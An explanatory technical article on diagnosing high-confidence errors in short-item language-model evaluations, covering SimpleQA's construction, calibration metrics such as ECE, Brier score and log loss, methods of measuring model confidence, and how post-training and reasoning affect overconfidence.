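# Interpreting High-Confidence Errors and Outliers in Model Evaluations on Short Items

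## What a confident error on a short item is

A short-item evaluation tests a language model with brief questions that each have one right answer, such as a name, a date, a number or an option letter. An item consists of a question and its answer key, which is the answer the evaluation treats as correct. A grader, which may be a fixed rule, a program or another model, compares the model's reply with the key and marks it right or wrong. Many evaluations also record the model's confidence, most simply by asking it to write a percentage next to its answer. A confident error is a reply that the grader marks wrong even though the measured confidence was above a preset threshold, such as 95%.

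Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, prints a typical case. A language model had to name the person who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. It answered "Geoffrey Hinton" and put its confidence at 93%. The key is Michio Sugeno. Suppose, purely to have a simpler number for the arithmetic below, that the model had written 98%. Anyone reading through the results would probably stop at this line and conclude that the model has a false belief about the prize. That may well be so. But there are five places where the fault can lie, and all of them leave the same line in the results:

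1. The model may lack the fact, hold a false one, or know the right name and still fail to produce it.
2. The confidence measurement may give too high a figure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models, rating four options of which only one could be right, gave them confidences that added up to roughly 198 to 315% when the options appeared as the models' own answers.
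3. The question may be ambiguous, so that the model answers one reading of it and the key another.
4. The answer key may be false.
5. The grader may reject a reply that agrees with the key.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) makes the same point about models that search documents with software tools: a wrong answer does not by itself show which component failed, and each component needs its own remedy. For short items, retraining a model does not correct a false key, and correcting the key does not fix a prompt that leads every model to give inflated percentages.

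### SimpleQA, and why short items look easy

SimpleQA, a widely used evaluation of this kind, is a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the strict rules that human annotators followed when writing the questions. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. An annotator could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, and had to ask which city or which company instead. The answer could not change over time, had to be available by the end of 2023, and needed a web page to support it. To ensure that the question was hard, the annotator saw four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong.

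A second annotator then answered every question without seeing the first annotator's answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed, if the second annotator doubted that the answer was indisputable and permanent, or if their sources all came from one website. About a third of the surviving answers are dates and about a quarter are names of people. Following written instructions, a ChatGPT model compares each reply with the answer key and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. To measure confidence, they asked the model being tested for its best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%.

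Short items are attractive because each reply contains one claim, so a reader doesn't have to decide how much each of dozens of true and false claims matters, as a long reply can require. A wrong mark therefore seems to mean only that the model lacked the answer, and high confidence seems to show that it also failed to detect this.

OpenAI's own quality check is a good reason to doubt this. A third annotator answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had wrongly marked 15 correct answers as errors. The annotator had made a mistake in 13, fewer than a quarter, by either giving an incomplete answer or contradicting the source they cited. The other 28 came from faulty items, which were ambiguously worded, had more than one correct answer, or asked about something on which reputable sources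 disagree.

That proportion does not carry over directly to models. The annotator could look things up and was right almost every time, which left few real mistakes among the 56. In the same paper, GPT-4o answered only 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly, so most of its answers marked wrong must be real mistakes. But a strong model's confident answers are more like the annotator's answers than GPT-4o's. The more often a model is right when it is sure, the larger the share of its remaining "errors" that come from faulty items and grading.

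### Calibration

Whether a confident error is surprising depends on how well confidence matches accuracy in general. The name for this match is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

Of the answers that such a model gives at 80%, 80% are right.

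No evaluation contains enough answers at each exact confidence level to check this directly, so analysts group the answers into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and calculate each bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Plotting accuracy against mean confidence gives a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below the diagonal. Later papers using the same kind of question report similar results. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which used SimpleQA's confidence prompt, reports high confidence in wrong answers across several model families. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), on a Korean counterpart, reports that models often put their confidence in wrong answers near 100%.

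Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin b, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, ignore its sign, weight it by the bin's share of all answers, and add up:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n(b) is the number of answers in the bin and n the number in the whole evaluation. Take an invented example with 1,000 answers. Two hundred have a mean confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 50%, three hundred have 75% and 66%, and five hundred have 95% and 91%. The gaps are 5, 9 and 4 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.7 points. For real values, Chhikara measured an ECE of 45 points for GPT-4o on SimpleQA's questions as written, and 3.7 points when the same questions came with four answer options. Calibration thus belongs to a model on a particular kind of test, and a figure from one format says little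 about another.

Large networks are not always overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were badly overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some later families were both accurate and well calibrated.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bins. This matters a good deal for confident errors, because a bin from 90 to 100% combines answers given at 91% confidence, of which 9% should be wrong, with answers given at 100%, of which none should be. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) therefore gave answers at exactly 100% their own bin in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

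### How many confident errors to expect

A perfectly calibrated model still makes confident errors, and its confidence determines how many to expect. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at 98% confidence. Each has a 2% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of errors is 20. If the errors are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. Most evaluations of this size would show between 11 and 29 errors.

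Twenty-two errors at 98% therefore need no explanation as a group, although any one of them may still have a false key. Forty-five need one because they are more than five standard deviations above the expected number. Zero errors would be just as odd, with a probability of about two in a billion, and would mean that the model was less confident than it should have been. An outlier is a count of errors too far from the expected count for chance to explain. A single error cannot qualify, however bad the answer looks, unless the model's confidence was exactly 100%. The expected number of errors is then zero, so one genuine error is enough to show that the confidence was too high.

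Confidence varies across real answers, so the expected number of errors is the sum of (1 − p) over all the answers, where p is the confidence in each, and the variance is the sum of p(1 − p). Suppose that of 1,000 answers above a 95% threshold, 600 have 96% confidence, 300 have 99% and 100 have 100%. The expected number of errors is 24 + 3 + 0 = 27, with a standard deviation of about 5. An analyst who used 95% as the confidence for every answer would expect 50 errors and might overlook a real excess.

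A chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran in 2026 illustrates the method. Each model read values off pictures of charts and stated its confidence, and each produced 102 scored answers. Mean confidence was 97.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and 97.8% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, so about two errors were expected from each. GPT-5.6-sol made three, slightly more than expected, while Gemini-3.1-Pro made sixteen. Even if all of Gemini-3.1-Pro's doubt fell on those sixteen answers, its mean confidence in them was still about 86%. Anthropic's Fable 5 also made three errors, but this was fewer than the eleven expected at its mean confidence of 89.3%.

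The count does not show which of the five places the errors came from. But in this quiz, eleven of Gemini-3.1-Pro's sixteen errors were on the simpler questions, and the five other models answered every one of those correctly, so false keys are an unlikely cause. The remaining possible causes are the model's reading of the images, its stated percentages, and a mismatch between how it writes answers and how the grader reads them.

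Three complications can make an excess look more telling than it is.

Errors are often not independent. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that 119 of SimpleQA's questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about others. In an extreme case, where 1,000 items fall into 100 families of ten and a model gets each family all right or all wrong, the expected number of errors at 98% is still 20, but the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 14. Forty-five errors would then be unremarkable, at less than two standard deviations above the expected number. Sánchez's quiz has a mild form of this problem because its 102 answers come from 34 questions with three variants each. But even if all three variants of a question always failed together, the standard deviation would be below three, and sixteen errors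 would still be far too many.

Item selection can also make a calibrated model look overconfident. SimpleQA, for example, kept only questions that at least one of four model replies got wrong. If a model answers 1,000 candidate questions at 98% confidence and gets 980 right, a filter that keeps all 20 failures but only a tenth of the successes leaves 118 questions. The model gets 17% of those wrong, though its confidence is still 98%. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions, and weaker for later models to the extent that they fail on different questions.

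Finally, the calculation assumes that every answer marked wrong is wrong. In OpenAI's quality check, 43 answers in 1,000 were marked wrong because of a fault in the item or the grader. If that rate held for confident answers, a model that was correct on exactly 98% of the answers it gave with 98% confidence would get about 62 wrong marks per 1,000 instead of 20. The rate is probably lower where models are confident, because those questions tend to be better documented. Even so, an excess as large as 45 could arise without any fault in the model or its confidence.

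### How much one error weighs

Two other measures score each answer separately and then average, without any bins. Let p be the confidence, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)². Log loss is the mean of −ln(p) for right answers and −ln(1 − p) for wrong ones. Lower is better for both. They are also proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. For the Brier score, if the true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q.

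The two measures differ in how they treat errors near certainty:

| Confidence | Log loss if right | Log loss if wrong | Brier if right | Brier if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

One error at 99% confidence adds 4.6 to the total log loss, as much as about 460 correct answers at 99%. The loss has no upper limit, and a single error at 100% makes the average infinite. Analysts therefore replace 100% with a slightly lower figure, but the choice is arbitrary, and the error adds 6.9 if they use 99.9% and 9.2 if they use 99.99%. If a model answers an item with full confidence and the answer key is wrong, that one item can change how two models rank in log loss.

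The Brier score caps the penalty for any one answer at 1, four times the penalty for an answer at 50%. Correct answers at 99% add almost nothing to the score, so a few errors still make up nearly all of a confident model's score. But the cap prevents any single item from overwhelming an entire evaluation, which is an advantage when a few percent of the items are faulty.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score to compare fifteen models, the newest from early 2026, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Choosing among four options at random and writing 25% every time yields an expected score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all of its confidences lay either near 25% or between 80 and 100%.

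A Brier score or a log loss measures more than calibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out that a model can be calibrated and still score poorly. For example, a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while one that is right 95% of the time and always gives 99% is overconfident but has a better score of about 0.05.

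### What the averages hide

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers at 98% confidence, all 20 errors could fall among 40 questions about the founding dates of towns. The model would then be right on only half of those questions despite its 98% confidence, which is a serious defect. Yet the bin's ECE would be exactly zero, because its accuracy and mean confidence are both 98%. The model's slight underconfidence on the other 960 answers, all correct, offsets its large overconfidence on the 40.

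A small group's miscalibration can also have little effect on ECE without any cancelling, because ECE weights each bin by its size. Suppose a model gave 98% confidence to its answers on the 119 Colombian questions and got only 40% of them right. If no other answer fell into the same bin and the model was perfectly calibrated on the rest of SimpleQA, the 58-point gap would add 1.6 points to its ECE. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. It would reflect the gap in the Colombian group, but it would still be zero for the 40 questions about towns. It is also unstable when bins are small. One error among five answers at 98% confidence produces a gap of 18 points.

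This kind of cancelling happens in practice. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on hard material, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and nearly all of them were underconfident on school-level science and reading questions. On the hardest version of a task of predicting how long a person will live, their confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance of success was 9.6%. Across all the models and question sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, which looks like moderate, general overconfidence.

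The Brier score and log loss cannot distinguish scattered errors from clustered ones, because they score each answer separately and add up the penalties. Twenty errors at 98% confidence give the same total whether they are scattered across the evaluation or all concern the founding of towns. Telling the two cases apart requires breaking down the results by what the items have in common.

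## How a model's confidence is measured, and what makes the figure too high

ECE, the scoring rules and the expected number of errors all require a confidence figure for each answer, but a language model has no single figure that an analyst can read off. Five methods of getting one are common, and for the same answer one may give 99% and another 60%.

### Token probability

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, each of which depends on the question and on the tokens already written:

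P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

If a surname has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, multiplying them gives the answer a confidence of 0.85. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so some analysts use the geometric mean instead, which here is about 0.95. Switching from one measure to the other can by itself move an answer across a confidence threshold.

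Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact string, which can be lower than the model's confidence in the answer. If a model puts all its probability on one date but splits it evenly between "12 May 1902" and "May 12, 1902", each string gets only 50%. Using the first token's probability alone can make the figure too high. If a model's probability is split between 1961 and 1969, and its tokenizer divides years into "196" and a final digit, the first token gets almost 100% and the uncertainty appears only in the second.

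First-token probability is most common in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. Analysts usually ignore all tokens except the option letters and rescale what remains, as Michael and colleagues did:

P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)).

This formula works if the model begins its reply with a letter, but many chat models begin with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly". If the four letters together have a probability of 3%, and A alone has 2%, the formula gives A a confidence of 67%, even though the model would hardly ever begin its reply with A.

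Written-out reasoning causes a worse problem. When a model has already written "therefore the answer should be C", the next answer letter is nearly certain to be C, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence and ran into exactly this. The underlying relation is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning),

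where the sum runs over all the chains of reasoning that the model might write. The final token shows only the last factor, for the one chain it did write. If 60% of a model's chains end in C and 40% in D, and the letter is 99% certain at the end of each, the model's overall probability for C is about 60%. An analyst who reads the last token sees 99%.

Token probabilities are also often unavailable. OpenAI's interface gave Michael and colleagues probabilities for only GPT-4o's five most likely tokens, so they counted the probability of any missing answer option as zero. Most leading closed reasoning models provide no token probabilities, so *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only confidence percentages that the models wrote themselves.

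### Asking the model

A second method has the model judge its answer. The analyst shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True":

P(True) = P("True" | question, answer, "Is this answer correct?").

P(True) avoids the problem with exact strings because the model judges a claim, so the wording matters less. But the model judges each answer separately, so its figures for competing answers need not add up to 100%. It could give 90% to Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of a prize and 85% to Michio Sugeno as the winner of the same prize.

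Stated confidence is even simpler to measure. The analyst asks the model for a number from 0 to 100, or a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and uses whatever the model writes. This method works with any model, and most evaluations of short items use it. However, the model generates the figure as ordinary text, so the figure follows patterns common in written text.

One of these habits is rounding. In a task that involved predicting how long people live, Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%. Because of this rounding, the exact wording of the threshold for confident errors matters. If a model only writes 90, 95 or 100%, "above 95%" selects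 only the answers at 100%, while "95% or more" may select half the evaluation.

The prompt also affects the confidence a model states. Chhikara's prompt for free answers defined 76 to 100 as high confidence. Its examples gave 91 to Paris as the capital of France and 87 to Oregon as the state between Washington and California, calling 87 "maximum confidence". A model that copies these examples will write about 90% for facts it never gets wrong. Another prompt might get 99% from the same model for the same answers, so a 95% threshold does not mean the same thing in every evaluation.

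A model's confidence figure may hardly vary. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports results for five models on 10,000 reasoning problems. The models' accuracy differed considerably, but most of their confidence values were above 90%.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Both P(True) and stated confidence depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open-weight models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For every question, they presented each of the four options once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message, and each time asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

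Models assigned higher confidence to the same answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a phrase on the verbal scale. The effect persisted in arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without options. For GPT-5.2, the one closed model in the study, the three differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

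The models rated an answer higher when it appeared in their own turn than when it came from a user, even though chat models tend to agree with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that an answer in the model's own turn serves as evidence that the model favoured it, since the model would otherwise have written something else. That inference was false in the experiment, because the researchers had inserted the answer. The two percentage prompts also differ slightly in wording ("your answer" and "the answer"), which may account for part of the gap.

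One recommended remedy is to present the model's answer as if the user had proposed it, which removes some of the excess confidence. Even when answers were presented as the user's, confidences in four mutually exclusive options added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure.

Asking about all the options at once helps more directly. Michael and colleagues did so, told the models that the probabilities should sum to 1, and rescaled any that did not. Suppose a model, asked about each option separately, gives 95, 60, 30 and 15%. These add up to 200%, so rescaling lowers the confidence in the first option from 95% to 47.5%. If that option were wrong, the answer would count as a confident error before rescaling but an unsure guess afterwards. Confidence on an item with no options can't be rescaled this way, so a figure of 95% would remain unchanged.

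### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

The two remaining measures use repetition. The analyst asks the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens. Sampling agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer:

agreement = (number of samples with the most common answer) / (number of samples).

Semantic entropy uses the whole distribution of answers. It first puts samples with the same meaning into one group, usually with the help of another model that checks whether each answer implies the other. If P(g) is the share of samples in group g, then

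entropy = −Σ P(g) × ln P(g).

Low entropy among a model's sampled answers means high confidence. Ten samples that split nine to one between two answers have an entropy of −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33. An even split gives 0.69, and ten identical answers give 0.

The grouping matters even when the answer is a name. Suppose that five samples read "Geoffrey Hinton", three "Geoffrey E. Hinton" and two "G. Hinton". Grouping them by exact string gives an agreement of 50% and an entropy of 1.03, which looks like serious doubt, while grouping them by meaning gives an agreement of 100% and an entropy of 0. Dates are harder to group by meaning. "March 1969" implies "1969" but not the other way round, so a strict rule that requires each answer to imply the other separates them, even though the grader might accept both.

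If a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, the entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Agreement between samples shows only that the model produces the answer reliably. A wrong answer that a model gives in every one of many samples is called a self-consistent error, and more sampling will not reveal it.

Ten samples are also too few to show that a model nearly always gives the same answer. A model that gives an answer only 74% of the time will still give it ten times in a row in about 5% of cases. Ruling out a true rate below 95% with the same assurance takes 59 identical samples. An evaluation that calls ten out of ten "100% confidence" therefore uses a much looser threshold than it seems to. The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, can also make the figure worthless. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, so the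 samples are almost guaranteed to agree.

Questions with more than one correct answer make confidence look too low when it is measured by agreement between samples. A model asked where Barack and Michelle Obama met might answer "Chicago" in half the samples and name the law firm in the other half. The entropy is 0.69 although the model is sure of both facts. Selecting errors with high agreement will therefore miss some ambiguous items that stated confidence may well pick up, since the model can be sure of whichever answer it wrote.

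### Hard questions and easy questions

Question difficulty affects stated confidence as much as the method does. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found this hard–easy effect in language models too.

They registered their analysis plan in advance, and five of their eleven models were reasoning models. Overconfidence was mean confidence minus accuracy, so that underconfidence came out negative. The law school logic problems show the effect best, because they were hard for some of the models and easy for others:

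| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 89% | +55 |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | +50 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42% | 81% | +39 |
| o3 | 97% | 82% | −15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | +1 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 were about equally confident, but one answered more than twice as many questions correctly as the other. The set is small, because Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 of 230 questions that every model had answered in a usable format.

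Such comparisons between models or subjects mix difficulty with other factors, so the researchers also built a test in which only the difficulty changes. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official American life tables give the true probability. For the 20-year margin, the models' average confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. For the 1-year margin, as the last section mentioned, they were far too confident.

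For each model, Michael and colleagues then calculated the slope at which overconfidence rises with difficulty. A model that guesses about as well as possible but always states the same confidence has a slope of 1. Claude Haiku 3's slope was 0.996, so its confidence hardly depended on the question. GPT-4o's was 0.60 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.05.

A model will be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones whenever its confidence only partly follows difficulty, even if it has no special bias towards confidence. For example, a hypothetical model might state a confidence halfway between 80% and its true chance of being right. On questions where that chance is 96%, it would state 88%, which is 8 points too low. On questions where the chance is 30%, it would state 55%, which is 25 points too high. Michael and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but the models in their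 study were also overconfident by 9 points on average, and they think partial sensitivity to difficulty explains only some of that.

Chhikara tested nine models, including three GPT-4 versions and four Llamas, on SimpleQA, on 2,922 questions from FaVIQ (which is derived from questions people really asked), and on 1,000 questions from the easier trivia set TriviaQA. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 45 points on SimpleQA, 32 on FaVIQ and 7 on TriviaQA, where it answered 90% of the questions correctly. SimpleQA's filter for hard questions probably accounts for part of the 45 points.

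### Offering wrong alternatives

Chhikara also ran all the questions a second time with four options: the right answer and three wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had written. The idea came from psychology, where asking people to consider the opposite of what they believe reduces overconfidence. On SimpleQA, ECE fell for every model, and GPT-4o's fell almost to zero.

The answer options probably did not make the models much more cautious. When a model is overconfident at nearly every level, its mean confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, this gives 80% without options (35 + 45) and 77% with them (73 + 4). For GPT-4o-mini, it gives about 83% and 79%. Confidence barely changed, while accuracy rose towards it. This is expected, because a model can recognise an answer that it could not recall, and even a guess has a one-in-four chance of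 being right.

On TriviaQA, by contrast, the options raised GPT-4o's ECE from 7.1 to 8.3 points and GPT-4-turbo's from 2.5 to 4.8. Chhikara suspects that the options inflated confidence on questions that were already easy, but this can be only part of the explanation. GPT-4o got 95.5% right with options, so even 100% confidence on every question would have made it overconfident by only 4.5 points on average. Some of the 8.3 points must be underconfidence, which ECE counts the same way as overconfidence because it ignores the sign of the error.

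GPT-4o's ECE also varied with the kind of answer. On SimpleQA without options, it was 53 points for numbers, 51 for people, 41 for dates and 35 for places. Options helped most on questions about people, raising the model's accuracy from 29% to 83%. Chhikara attributes the difficulty of these questions to similar names and overlapping roles, which a list of candidates helps to sort out. GPT-4o-mini's false names may also have been easier to eliminate than its false dates. Either way, the right baseline for a group of confident errors about people is the model's usual record on people, rather than its record on the whole test.

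### What post-training changes

A base model is a language model trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check.

Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, and OpenAI in its GPT-4 technical report, reported that base models' token probabilities matched their accuracy well and that post-training made the match worse. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the percentages post-trained models wrote were better calibrated than their token probabilities. This finding helped make stated confidence the standard measure.

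A small calculation shows why reinforcement learning can have this effect. Suppose that, on the evidence in the training text, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. A base model learns by minimising log loss, a proper scoring rule, and its best policy is to give A a probability of 0.6. Now reward the model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

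0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest at p = 1. The model does best by always answering A. Its token probability and its sampling agreement both go to 100%, and it is still right only 60% of the time. Mei and colleagues give the same reason in general terms: the usual objectives of reinforcement learning are not proper scoring rules.

Human preferences can also make a model's confidence too high. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the reward models used in training, which predict what raters will like, often give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct.

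To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models in three versions: the base model, the post-trained model with a plain text prompt, and the post-trained model in a chat. When confidence was measured from token probabilities, the average ECE was 6.2 points for the base models, 19.3 after post-training and 22.0 in the chat format, so most of the increase came from post-training. Accuracy rose by about 4 points with post-training and by about 1 more with the chat format. The total increase in ECE varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B went from 5.7 to 10.9 points, and the smallest Gemma went from 6.2 to 42.1.

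The other measures got worse as well. These are averages over the six models, in points of ECE:

| Measure | Base model | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 6 | 22 |
| P(True) | 10 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |
| Stated confidence in words | 34 | 50 |

The figures are so high partly because the researchers scored the confidence in all four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that writes 90% for every option has an ECE of 65 points on this test, even if it would always pick the right one. So the table does not contradict the findings of Tian and colleagues, who looked only at the answers models gave. Michael and colleagues also found stated confidence slightly better than token probability in most of their comparisons for GPT-4o and two Llama models, but they took token probabilities after written reasoning, which inflated them. The best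 measure depends on the model and on how it is asked.

### Longer reasoning

It is less clear whether reasoning at length makes a model's confidence more accurate. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, the reasoning models did much better than the chat models. Their ECE averaged 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the chat models, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48.

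Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets, including SimpleQA, using four prompt styles. The models often stated more than 85% confidence when they were wrong. Increasing the amount of reasoning from low to high made them more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong.

The two studies measured different things. Michael and colleagues compared different models, so the gap may reflect other differences between newer, larger models and older, smaller ones. Some of the reasoning models had probably also memorised the life tables. An automatic check found clear use of specific table values in 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the hard–easy effect remained when the researchers removed all suspicious replies. The kind of task matters too, because a model can work out the chance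 that someone dies within five years of a given age, but not a name or date it never learned. When it has to guess a name or date, additional reasoning may only give it more reasons for the guess.

In an example from Mei and colleagues, a model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It reasoned from Serra's age and early career and answered 1961, with a stated confidence of 75%. The reference answer is 1969. Mei and colleagues then gave this reasoning back to a model and told it to find flaws. The model's critique was that the answer relied on inexact guesses about the artists' lives, and it lowered the confidence to 20%.

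In tests, a second pass instructing the model to look for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This instruction can also lower confidence in right answers, so it is worth trying on a model's correct answers before using it to explain the wrong ones.

### Checking an error against a second measure

Whether an error counts as high-confidence depends on how confidence is measured. It makes sense to check whether the confidence is also high under a different measure before looking for a false belief in the model or a wrong answer in the key.

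Take the earlier case of 1,000 answers at 98% stated confidence with 45 errors, where 20 were expected. Suppose the analyst samples every question 20 times and finds that 330 of the answers have an agreement below 70%, 30 of the errors among them:

| Agreement | Answers | Errors | Expected at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 330 | 30 | 6.6 |
| 70% or more | 670 | 15 | 13.4 |

All of the excess errors are in answers that the model does not give reliably, and for these the 98% figure was too high. The remaining 15 errors are about as many as a calibrated model would make. Each may still deserve a look, but their number needs no special explanation. Sampling only the 45 errors would not have shown this, because the analyst would not have known how many correct answers also have low agreement.

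The cut-off for the second measure needs its own justification, because 95% agreement and 95% stated confidence are different quantities, and the model's accuracy may be 80% at either. One solution is to set each threshold where the model reaches the desired accuracy on other items of the same kind, though wrong answer keys distort this accuracy too.

The choice of which two measures to pair also matters. A stated percentage and a stated phrase share most of their faults. For a short answer without reasoning, sampled at the standard temperature of 1, token probability and sampling agreement estimate the same quantity, because the share of samples with a given answer approaches the model's total probability for it as the number of samples grows. Post-training that concentrates the probability on one answer therefore raises both. With reasoning, sampling adds information because every sample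 takes a new path to the answer.

Another option is to add distracting material to the prompt. If an irrelevant sentence changes the model's answer, a stated confidence of 98% was too high. *CaliDist* measures how far the answer and its confidence shift, and adjusts the original confidence accordingly. In tests with six models on seven text classification tasks, this reduced the average ECE from 23 to 7 points. The gain may not be as large for names and dates, which, unlike classification labels, don't come from a fixed list.

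## Confident errors from missing or false knowledge

If a wrong answer still has high confidence under a second measure, and the question and its answer key are sound, the fault probably lies in what the model has learned. It may have guessed because it never learned the fact. It may have learned a falsehood repeated in its training text. Or it may represent the question in a form that hides the answer, as when it has to count letters. All three errors are scored the same way, but the model's answers follow different patterns when the analyst asks again.

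### Why true training text still leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of such errors, a mathematical argument that producing only valid answers is at least as hard as sorting answers into valid and invalid ones. Anything that makes valid answers hard to tell from invalid ones therefore also makes it hard to answer correctly.

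Their proof uses a base model as a classifier. Take all plausible statements of some kind, and call the valid ones V and the false ones E. Assume that the training text contains no false statements. Now set a test in which half the statements come from the same distribution as the training text and half are random picks from E. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and rejects it otherwise. Then

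err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_class is the classifier's error rate on the test. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution. It measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its log loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

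The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. A false statement that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_class. When the classifier rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. If δ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold. True statements there can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest goes to false ones.

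For example, suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the true date. The true date makes up half the test, so err_class is 1/2. With a δ of 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

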